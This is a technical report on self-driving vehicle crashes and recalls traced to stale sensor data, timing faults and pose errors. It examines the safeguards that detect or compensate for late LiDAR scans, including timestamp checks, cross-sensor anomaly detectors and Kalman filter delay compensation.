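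TuSimple blamed the crash on human error. It told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in a report that the computer had not been initialised and that the crew should not have tried to engage the system. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told The Wall Street Journal that this explanation was misleading. They argued that a crew should never be able to engage a system that isn't working properly, and that the software should not allow such a sharp turn at 65 mph.

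TuSimple's fix supports the researchers' view. The company grounded its fleet, commissioned a review and added automatic checks that prevent anyone from engaging the system until it is fully functional. The software needed those checks from the start if a single missed step by the crew could send an old command to the steering. TuSimple later announced that the federal trucking regulator had closed its investigation without penalties and that NHTSA had not opened one.

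The failure occurred between planning and control. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the truck's scans, clocks or pose estimate were wrong. But as in a stale-scan error, the software treated old data as current.

The researchers also argued that a truck should not respond to commands even a couple of hundredths of a second old. A truck travelling at 29 m/s moves 0.6 m in 20 ms. The same limit would not work for LiDAR scans, because Autoware takes an average of 120 ms to turn a scan into a pose. A stack therefore needs a different age limit at each stage.

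### A false alarm in Fremont

On 28 October 2021, a Pony.ai test car in driverless mode turned right in Fremont, California, and hit a street sign on the median. No one was injured. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022), which contains Pony.ai's account, traces the crash to a diagnostic check in the planning system. The check wrongly treated a tiny rounding error as a mismatch in the car's location and shut down the driving system. Less than 2.5 seconds later, momentum carried the car into the sign.

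Rounding errors are normal in computing because computers store most decimal fractions to a limited number of digits, so two calculations of the same quantity can give slightly different results. In a widely used number format, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, and a test of whether this equals 0.3 fails. Pony.ai did not explain in its report how its check compared locations, but it stated that the discrepancy was inconsequential and that there was no real mismatch.

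Pony.ai corrected the code that evening so that the check handled rounding errors correctly, and updated all three affected driving systems the next day. The report describes no change to what the car does when the driving system shuts down, although the shutdown turned a false alarm into a collision. A car coasting at 5 m/s can travel 12 m in two and a half seconds. Unlike in Tucson, there was presumably no safety driver to take over, because the car was in driverless mode.

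The two crashes have opposite implications for how strict safety checks should be. A check on the command's age could have prevented the truck's turn, whereas the car would probably have driven on safely without its location check. Stricter checks catch more bad data but also reject more good data. Even a check that gives a false alarm only once in a million runs will give one about every 28 hours of driving if it runs ten times a second. The car's response to an alarm therefore matters as much as how often the alarm is right.

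### Alice and the concrete barrier

Alice, a converted four-wheel-drive van, was the California Institute of Technology's entry in the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles organised by a US military research agency. It estimated its pose from GPS and an IMU, and its software used that estimate to map the obstacles detected by several LiDARs. Cremean, a member of the team, describes the crash in detail in a thesis.

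| Time after the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | Two medium-range LiDARs stop working |
| 30 minutes | Power lines interfere with GPS reception, and the pose estimate relies heavily on the IMU |
| 31 minutes | Alice stops to correct about 4 m of drift, then sets off again too soon |
| 32 minutes | Alice hits a concrete barrier at 6.3 m/s |
| After the crash | The software corrects the position by about 9.5 m |

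The stop at 31 minutes relied on a software fix made during the qualifying event. In a tunnel on Alice's first qualifying run, its estimated position drifted outside the permitted corridor, and the vehicle reversed repeatedly until the organisers ended the run. The team then changed the software to correct its estimate whenever Alice was stationary, because its true speed was then known to be zero. Alice completed its other three qualifying runs, though with frequent stops.

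In the race, the GPS receiver reported large signal errors, so the software gave its measurements little weight and the estimate moved towards them very slowly. After a few seconds, the software wrongly treated the estimate as settled. In a Kalman filter with a gain K of 0.01, for example, an error of 4 m shrinks by only 4 cm in the first update, so an estimate that is still far from the truth can look almost steady.

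Alice then drove off with a wrong heading. In the last five seconds before the crash, it faced about 8 degrees west of south, while its estimated direction of travel was about 2 degrees west of south. At the impact speed, a 6-degree difference moves a vehicle 0.66 m sideways every second, or 3.3 m in five seconds. Cremean elsewhere puts the heading error at about 8 degrees, which would increase the five-second sideways movement to 4.4 m.

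The long-range LiDAR detected the barriers, but the software put them in the wrong place on the map. The medium-range LiDARs, which might have corrected this, were still not working. By the time the short-range LiDAR detected the barrier, Alice was almost touching it. The map then showed two parallel rows of barriers where there was only one.

Cremean blames the crash mainly on the wrong pose estimate, but also on the failed LiDARs and on software that allowed high speeds based on long-range data alone. Alice's supervisory program for handling faults did not prevent the crash because the software assigned high confidence to the wrong pose. Reid and colleagues consider this the most dangerous situation.

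Moore, Huang and colleagues give a different explanation in *Simultaneous Local and Global State Estimation for Robotic Navigation*. They write that Alice's position jumped when GPS recovered, and that the vehicle kept responding to obstacles recorded before the jump. Cremean reports that the software cleared the map before Alice set off again. Cremean's account is more convincing on this point because it draws on the vehicle's own records.

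According to Moore and colleagues, Caltech changed its design for the 2007 race to one much like theirs. The Moore team's software records nearby obstacles in a local coordinate system that follows the vehicle's measured movement, and it uses GPS only to relate that system to the wider world. A GPS correction therefore changes the car's estimated position on the route but does not shift nearby obstacles relative to the car. The team had seen the need for this in their own data, in which a GPS error shifted a car's estimated position by 3.8 m even though the car had an expensive navigation system.

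Alice's crash is the only one of the three in which a wrong pose led to a collision. It gives real-world support to the later steps of the curb collision that Shahriar and colleagues simulated, but the support is limited because Alice did not localise by matching LiDAR scans and its error came from GPS interference. The crash also required several failures at once, so a test that injects one fault at a time would miss it.

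### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi recalled 30,931 SU7 electric cars because of faulty time synchronisation. *Xiaomi Automobile recalls 31,000 SU7s for first time* (Shen) reports that the fault could affect how the parking assistant detected stationary obstacles. Xiaomi had received 255 complaints, the earliest in mid-November 2024, according to *Xiaomi announces first SU7 recall over parking assist glitch* (McDee, 2025). One owner reported scratches and collisions while the car was parking itself.

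CarNewsChina attributes the fault to a cloud service whose time synchronisation occasionally failed. Xiaomi added protective measures to the service and then updated the cars' software remotely. The reports do not explain how the cloud service affected the cars, and they do not mention LiDAR. The fault disrupted obstacle detection at parking speeds rather than localisation. It is still the closest public case to this report's subject, and it shows that timing faults can affect tens of thousands of customers' cars.

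US recalls of driverless cars have mostly had causes other than stale data or a doubted position. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes a Zoox robotaxi's crash in Las Vegas in April 2025 to its overconfident prediction of another car's movement. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), on Waymo's school bus recall, describes a decision error in which a car waiting for a bus could move off again because its software determined that the car was in the bus's way. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that two further Waymo recalls in November 2026 concerned closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control.

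Two other recalls involve behaviour that a wrong pose could produce. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) covers 332 Zoox vehicles that crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections. The defect description fits a late turn caused by a pose error and a badly chosen path equally well.

The other recall followed 21 incidents involving Avride cars, some of which changed lanes without giving way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride's software could make "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". Avride responded by restricting lane changes and blocking them when another vehicle was in the way. That fix suggests a planning fault, although such restrictions can reduce bad manoeuvres whatever their cause.

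### Why a timing fault could go unnoticed

No company or regulator appears to have publicly attributed a road crash to corrupted LiDAR timing. This is only weak evidence that such crashes are rare, because public records often contain too little detail to identify one.

Some recall reports leave the field for the cause blank. One is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 Waymo cars that could drive into freeway construction zones. Elsewhere in the report, Waymo attributes the behaviour to giving other hazards too much priority "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The report doesn't show how many of the incidents came from each, or why the software failed to recognise a zone. The field is also blank in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed after one of its cars encountered a flooded road.

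Companies also write these reports themselves. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022) quotes a passage from TuSimple's report to NHTSA that mentions the uninitialised computer but not the old command. The Wall Street Journal reported the command after seeing an internal document. Pony.ai filed its recall report four months after the Fremont crash, and only after NHTSA had told the company that the agency believed there was a safety defect. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that NHTSA then began reviewing whether Pony.ai's crash reports had been accurate and on time.

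Outside researchers could look for a timing fault in a vehicle's logs, but companies rarely publish them. Alice is an exception because it was a university project, and Cremean's thesis includes graphs of its estimated heading up to the impact. The pose estimate had failed, so the team worked out the true heading from the row of barriers, which they knew ran north to south.

An investigator looking for a timing fault would need a similar outside reference, because the recorded timestamps may be wrong. Suppose a car hits a curb because its software treated half-second-old scans as current. The log would contain scans with recent timestamps, poses that fit those scans and steering commands that suit those poses. Replaying the log gives the localisation software the same false timestamps, so the replay will probably produce the same wrong poses without revealing the cause. If an overloaded computer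 caused the fault, a replay on a faster machine may not reproduce it.

The crash scene may not reveal the fault either. A pose that merely lags behind the car becomes correct once the car stops, so the last recorded pose could match where the car came to rest, even if it was several metres wrong just before impact. A better test would compare records from separate sensors during the crash. An IMU registers the impact as a sudden jolt, and the LiDAR scans should show the car slowing at the same moment. If they show it half a second later, the scans were probably late or wrongly timestamped. This comparison is possible only if the car saved its raw scans and the investigator can access them.

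## Checks that detect or compensate for late scans

Synchronised clocks and spare computing capacity prevent many timing faults. A driving stack can catch some of the rest at several points between the sensor and the steering. The table lists the main safeguards in the order they act on a scan.

| Safeguard | Where it acts | Can catch or correct | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated timestamps and sequence numbers | Sensor and network | Altered timestamps, repeated scans | A wrong clock in the sensor |
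| Limits on age and spacing | Arrival of the scan | Long delays, jitter | Clock offsets, stale scans with regular timestamps |
| Comparison with camera images | Alongside perception | Stale scans, large clock offsets | Some faults that affect both sensors |
| Match score and running time | Scan matcher | Poor or slow matches | Stale scans that fit the map |
| Delay compensation | Kalman filter | Delay and jitter with correct timestamps | False timestamps |
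| Plausibility check | Kalman filter | Large, sudden pose errors | Small or gradual pose errors |
| Comparison with motion sensors | After localisation | Frozen scans, sudden jumps | A steady lag at constant speed |

### Protecting and checking timestamps

Shahriar and colleagues propose protecting timestamps with cryptographic signatures, hardware clocks and sequence numbers that only increase. A signature lets the receiving computer check which device wrote a timestamp and whether it has been changed since. But a sensor whose clock is 100 ms ahead will still sign timestamps that are 100 ms too late. Comparing several time sources, such as PTP, satellite time and a local clock, could reveal that error.

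Sequence numbers help with accidental faults too. If the LiDAR numbers each scan at capture and number 57 arrives twice, the second copy is stale regardless of its timestamp. Shahriar and colleagues did not test these protections, and they acknowledge that the protections add overhead.

The simplest check is to compare a scan's timestamp with the current time when the scan arrives. Autoware's *ndt scan matcher* allows a difference of one second by default, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 m. This limit can detect a LiDAR that has stopped or a queue that has badly backed up, but not a scan that is 300 ms late or a much older scan with a new timestamp.

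Autoware.Auto's *ndt failure analysis* lists old scans among the inputs that can make scan matching fail, and suggests checking that timestamps advance smoothly. A simple measure is the variance of the gaps between timestamps divided by the square of their mean. Gaps that alternate between 80 and 120 ms give 400/10,000, or 0.04, while gaps of exactly 100 ms give zero. The check can detect jitter, but it misses a constant clock offset or a repeated scan with a regular timestamp, because these also give zero.

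### Formal limits on misalignment

Software that combines sensors needs a limit on how far apart in time their measurements can be. Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion Against Temporal Misalignment*, revise a definition that Kuhse and other researchers published in 2024. The 2024 definition starts from a single reference time t*, at which every sensor should ideally take its measurement. The misalignment is the largest difference between t* and any actual measurement time. A fusion program is robust for a time limit Δ and an error limit ε if

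error ≤ ε whenever every measurement time is within Δ of t*

For example, if Δ = 10 ms and ε = 0.5 m, measurements within 10 ms of the reference time can shift a detected object's estimated position by at most 0.5 m from where perfectly aligned data would place it.

This definition works poorly when a system takes measurements at different times on purpose. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second, a LiDAR takes five scans a second, and the software combines two images with each scan. The images are 100 ms apart, so even the best reference time is 50 ms from each, and the definition gives a misalignment of 50 ms for a system that is working perfectly. If each image can also be 1 ms early or late, the figure rises to 51 ms, nearly all of it from the intended spacing.

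An alignment set replaces the single reference time with a list of intended relationships. If the two images have times c₁ and c₂, the scan has time l, and the scan should fall midway between the images, the two errors are

spacing error = c₂ − c₁ − 100 ms

centring error = l − (c₁ + c₂)/2

The misalignment is the larger of the two errors in absolute value. For images at 0 and 101 ms and a scan at 53 ms, the errors are 1 ms and 2.5 ms, so the misalignment is 2.5 ms. Under the 2024 definition, it would be at least 50.5 ms.

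Kuhse and colleagues tested both approaches on KITTI recordings, using a fusion method from Autoware and images 200 ms apart. With perfect timing, the 2024 definition gave a misalignment of 100 ms, corresponding to an average position error of 0.27 m for detected objects. The alignment set that matched the sensor arrangement gave zero misalignment and zero position error. A set written for a different arrangement also gave a misalignment of 100 ms, so the benefit depends on describing the system correctly.

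The choice of relationships also determines whether a shared delay counts as an error. If all three measurements are 100 ms late, the relative set above gives an error of zero, while an anchored set, which compares each measurement with a fixed time, gives 100 ms. Object detection may tolerate a shared delay if only the match between sensors matters, but a localisation program that treats the result as current will misplace a car travelling at 10 m/s by 1 m if the delay is 100 ms.

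The robustness figures are estimates from 77,500 sampled combinations of measurement times for each setting, not proven limits. For one relative set, the largest position error found was 4.75 m with misalignments of up to 100 ms, but 3.88 m with misalignments of up to 200 ms. The 200 ms limit includes every case allowed by the 100 ms limit, so the sampling at 200 ms must have missed cases with larger errors.

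These definitions help engineers decide how much misalignment a system can tolerate, but a running car can calculate misalignment only from timestamps. A false timestamp can therefore make a large misalignment appear to be zero.

### Comparing scans with camera images

A late scan shows the surroundings as they were earlier, so it may not match a current camera image even if the timestamps agree. Shahriar and colleagues built two detectors based on such mismatches. They described the first in the DejaVu study and presented the later one, AION, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

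AION converts each image and each scan into a list of 256 numbers. During training, it learns to produce similar lists for an image and a scan from the same moment, and the penalty for similarity increases with the time between them. In use, it compares several recent images with several recent scans. When the timing is correct, each image is most similar to the scan paired with it. AION uses an algorithm called dynamic time warping to look for the sequence of pairings with the highest total similarity. It gives a high anomaly score if that total is low or if the best pairings match images with scans other than their own.

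DejaVu's detector makes similar comparisons across three consecutive messages. It feeds the results to a one-class support vector machine, a statistical model that learns the pattern of normal data and flags anything unusual.

The researchers report the area under the curve (AUC) for both detectors. This is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty example gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

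| Detector and fault | KITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| DejaVu, constant misalignment | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| DejaVu, random misalignment | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| AION, LiDAR only, seven fault patterns | 0.92–0.97 | 0.93–0.98 |
| AION, camera and LiDAR frozen together | 0.13 | 0.10 |

AION's average AUC was about 0.95 for faults in either sensor alone. These faults included frozen data, jitter, gradual drift and delays typical of a busy processor. Shahriar and colleagues also tried detecting faults from the variance of the gaps between timestamps, but the AUC was often below 0.8 on KITTI and below 0.7 on nuScenes. Comparing content therefore worked considerably better than checking timestamps alone.

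AION's result in the last row of the table is worse than guessing. When both sensors freeze at the same moment, each repeated image still matches its repeated scan, so AION usually gives the faulty data a lower anomaly score than healthy data. DejaVu's detector did much better on constant misalignment, although that test also affected both sensors. This may be because its model examines all the similarities, including the unusually high ones between supposedly different moments. However, a stationary car in a still street produces much the same pattern. Shahriar and colleagues suggest adding data from the IMU or the car's internal network, which would show whether the car is moving.

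Comparing LiDAR scans with camera images also requires a camera with a suitable view. The simulated car that hit a curb in Tokyo had only a traffic-light camera, so neither detector could have run on it as designed.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

The AUC does not show how a detector performs at a given alarm threshold. In a preliminary test, Shahriar and colleagues set AION's threshold so that fewer than 1% of healthy windows (short sequences of images and scans) would trigger an alarm. At that setting, AION caught 23 to 60% of windows with LiDAR faults on KITTI and 29 to 49% on nuScenes, depending on the fault pattern. When the camera and LiDAR froze together, it caught 6% on KITTI and 0.3% on nuScenes.

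At ten scans a second, a detector checks 36,000 windows an hour. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. If a one-second fault occurs once in 100 hours of driving and the detector catches half of the affected windows, it would raise about five correct alarms and 36,000 false ones over those 100 hours.

Requiring three alarms in a row before responding would reduce false alarms. If the windows were independent, a 1% false-alarm rate would fall to one in a million. But the windows overlap and an unusual scene can last for several seconds, so false alarms would probably cluster and the reduction would be smaller. Waiting for the third alarm also delays any response by at least 0.2 seconds.

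For lasting faults, the per-window detection rate makes AION look weaker than it is. A one-second fault spans ten windows, so a detector that catches half of all windows would miss the whole fault only about once in a thousand times if the windows were independent. Shahriar and colleagues point out that some windows within a longer fault contain only slight misalignment, which lowers the per-window rate. A more useful test would measure how long AION takes to detect each fault and how many false alarms it raises per hour of ordinary driving.

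AION needs little computing time. On an older graphics card, each check took 3.26 ms, about 3% of the time between scans at ten scans a second.

### Poor and slow matches

According to TIER IV, the scan matcher publishes no pose when it rejects a match for scoring too low. A missing pose is therefore further evidence of a fault, but it can mean either that the matcher has rejected a scan or that the program has failed. TIER IV's test software tells the two apart by monitoring the matcher's running time, which the matcher publishes constantly.

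Autoware's documentation also gives a default limit of 100 ms for the running time and describes a longer time as a sign that matching has probably failed. Takano's test took up to 193 ms on difficult input, which would exceed this limit. The alarm can detect overload, but it measures only matching time, so a scan that waited 300 ms in a queue and then matched in 40 ms would not trigger it.

ROS Index's *autoware_ndt_scan_matcher* lists another useful measurement, the distance between the matcher's starting pose and its result. If a car is travelling at 10 m/s and a scan suddenly has a timestamp 100 ms too late, the match will be about 1 m behind the starting pose. The score may be excellent, but the distance will be unusually large. But if the fault continues, the filter's estimate also moves back, the next search starts closer to the wrong pose, and the distance shrinks again, so this check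 would have to catch the fault soon after it began. The documentation lists the distance as debugging output, and its description does not mention an alarm.

### Delay compensation in the Kalman filter

In TIER IV's trace, Autoware took about 120 ms on average to produce a pose from a scan. Autoware's *kalman_filter* describes how the software corrects for such a delay.

The filter stores its current state and a series of past ones. According to Autoware's *ekf localizer*, it keeps 50 states by default, which are 20 ms apart at its usual 50 Hz. At each prediction step, the filter adds a new current state, moves the others back one place and drops the oldest. When a pose arrives, the software subtracts its timestamp from the current time to find the delay, then compares the pose with the state stored for that moment. The difference corrects every stored state:

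corrected state i = state i + Kᵢ × (late pose − state at the pose's timestamp)

Each state has its own gain Kᵢ, because an error in the past state may not have carried over fully to the current one. For a single coordinate,

Kᵢ = Cᵢₛ / (Cₛₛ + R)

where Cᵢₛ is the covariance between the errors in state i and in the state at the timestamp, Cₛₛ is the variance of the latter, and R is the variance of the measurement. If the car's motion since the timestamp is well known, the two errors are almost the same, so the current state gets nearly the full correction.

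Suppose a car is travelling at a steady 10 m/s. The filter estimates that the car is now 101.0 m along a street and that it was at 100.0 m 100 ms ago, five steps back. A pose now arrives from a scan captured 100 ms ago and correctly puts the car at 100.6 m at that time. The car is therefore at 101.6 m now. The gain K is 0.5 for both the current state and the state five steps back.

| | Correct timestamp | Timestamp 100 ms too late |
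|---|---|---|
| Delay the filter calculates | 100 ms | 0 ms |
| Stored state it compares | 100.0 m | 101.0 m |
| Difference | +0.6 m | −0.4 m |
| New current estimate | 101.3 m | 100.8 m |
| Remaining error | 0.3 m | 0.8 m |

With the correct timestamp, the filter moves the estimate forward by 0.3 m and reduces its error from 0.6 to 0.3 m. With the false timestamp, the same accurate pose moves the estimate backwards and increases the error from 0.6 to 0.8 m. If later scans have the same fault and the gain stays at 0.5, the error grows to 0.9 m, then 0.95 m, and approaches 1 m, which is the car's speed multiplied by the timestamp error.

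Compensation handles jitter as well as constant delay, because the filter calculates the delay separately for each pose. It corrects only the delay that occurs after the scan is timestamped. If a scan waits 100 ms before a program timestamps it and the pose is ready 120 ms later, the filter corrects for the 120 ms but not for the earlier wait.

Engineers can correct a known, constant clock offset by setting a fixed delay in the filter, where the default delay is zero. If tests show that every timestamp is 20 ms too late, a setting of 20 ms would correct the error. A fixed delay doesn't work for an offset that changes.

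The number of stored states limits how much delay the filter can handle. For a filter with 50 states, Autoware gives a valid delay range of 0 to 49 steps, or up to 0.98 seconds at the default rate. This upper limit is close to the matcher's one-second limit on a scan's age and far above the 172 ms maximum in TIER IV's trace.

### Rejecting implausible poses

Before using a pose, Autoware also checks how far it is from the filter's prediction. ROS Index's *autoware_ekf_localizer* says that the filter ignores a pose if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds a threshold. This distance expresses the difference relative to the expected uncertainty. For a single coordinate, it is

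|measured position − predicted position| / √(σₚ² + σₘ²)

where σₚ and σₘ are the standard deviations of the prediction and the measurement.

Suppose the two position uncertainties are 0.3 m and 0.4 m, which combine to 0.5 m, and the filter rejects any pose that differs from its prediction by more than 3 times the combined uncertainty. At 10 m/s, a timestamp that is suddenly 100 ms too late causes a difference of about 1 m, or 2 times the combined uncertainty, so the filter accepts the pose. At 30 m/s, the difference is about 3 m, or 6 times the combined uncertainty, so the filter rejects it.

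Rejection helps only briefly, because the filter's uncertainty grows without new poses. Once σₚ reaches 1 m, the same 3 m difference gives a distance of only 2.8, and the filter accepts the wrong pose. The check can also reject a correct pose when a fault ends, because the prediction may be wrong by then.

The filter can also divide a correction into several smaller parts so that the estimated position does not jump each time a LiDAR pose arrives. This gives the controller a steadier input, but it could make a fault harder to notice because it also smooths wrong corrections.

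### Switching to inertial navigation

Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, present a defence called ISD-SLAM, which compares the LiDAR-based path with the car's motion sensors. It calculates one error for the direction of travel and another for speed, then combines them:

D = w₁ × direction error + w₂ × speed error

If D exceeds a threshold, the software discards the LiDAR-based pose and continues on inertial navigation, which estimates movement from sources such as the IMU and wheel-speed sensors. When D returns to normal, the software restarts SLAM and joins the new path to the old one.

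In simulation on two test routes, 96% of ISD-SLAM's alarms were correct (precision 0.96), and it caught 97% of the faulty cases (recall 0.97). It also limited the sudden growth in position error, though Nagata and colleagues show this only in a graph. The test used spoofed scans, in which an outside laser had added false points, and did not include late scans.

Some late scans should trigger the same alarm. If the LiDAR data freeze, LiDAR odometry will probably show almost no movement while the wheel sensors still show the car's speed. But D stays near zero if the delay is constant and the car drives steadily, for the same reason that steady driving hides a clock offset. During braking at 4 m/s², a 100 ms delay would create a speed difference of 0.4 m/s, which might not exceed the threshold.

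The threshold and the weights w₁ and w₂ also need tuning. Nagata and colleagues chose them in simulation on separate routes, and acknowledge that the best weights for an unknown route remain difficult to find. To join the two paths, they assume the car kept a constant velocity between the alarm and the restart. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² for one second during that time, this assumption alone causes an error of 2 m.

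### What the car should do after an alarm

Inertial navigation can replace LiDAR only briefly, because its errors grow with time and distance. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s loses its LiDAR pose while its estimated heading is wrong by 1 degree. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s², it stops after 25 m and ends up 0.44 m to one side of its intended path, which is the full sideways limit that Reid and colleagues give for a mid-size car on a local street. Braking at 4 m/s² halves the stopping distance to 12.5 m and the sideways error to 0.22 m, but gives the driver behind less time to react.

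On a freeway, even hard braking may not keep the car in its lane. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 30 m/s travels 112.5 m before it stops, and the same heading error moves it almost 2 m sideways over that distance. A car that relies on LiDAR for localisation therefore needs another way to stay in its lane at high speed, such as camera detection of lane markings.

Shahriar and colleagues suggest giving doubtful sensor data less weight and, if confidence is low, slowing down, leaving more space or reducing the level of automation. Slowing down helps immediately because halving the speed halves the position error from a given delay, but it cannot correct a scan match that has already converged on the wrong position.

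The response should also depend on how reliable the alarm is. A car could give less weight to one scan every ten seconds with little harm, but it could not brake that often. In Fremont, a false alarm led to a crash because the Pony.ai car's driving system shut down completely. A staged response would reserve stopping for faults that persist or are detected by several independent checks. It would also need to account for obstacles, because late scans can hide another vehicle even while inertial navigation keeps the pose accurate.

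When fresh scans return, the matcher may start too far from the correct pose to find it. Engineers could then use a separate function in Autoware's matcher that finds the initial position by trying many starting poses. Ideally, the car would be stationary during this step, because a late scan would then show the same walls as a current one.

### Few tests include driving

Shahriar and colleagues tested their detectors on recordings. They also ran AION on a laboratory bench similar to the one in the DejaVu study. Its anomaly score rose with the misalignment and fell after the fault ended. AION was meant to withhold doubtful results from planning, but the bench had no vehicle, so the test could not show whether this would prevent a collision or cause an unnecessary stop. Nagata and colleagues measured the estimated path with and without ISD-SLAM, but did not use the estimate to steer a car.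 Kuhse and colleagues also used recordings.

Autoware's own safeguards have been used more in driving. Its delay compensation is part of the standard localisation software, so it was probably active when Shahriar and colleagues' simulated car hit the curb. If so, the collision is consistent with the worked example above, in which compensation fails because the timestamp is false. But the researchers did not repeat the drive with compensation switched off or with correctly timestamped late scans, so the result does not show how much protection compensation normally gives.

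Researchers could test each safeguard directly by running the same simulated routes with and without late scans, and with the safeguard on and off. This would show whether the safeguard prevents lane departures and collisions when scans are late, and how often it makes the car slow down or stop unnecessarily when they are on time.
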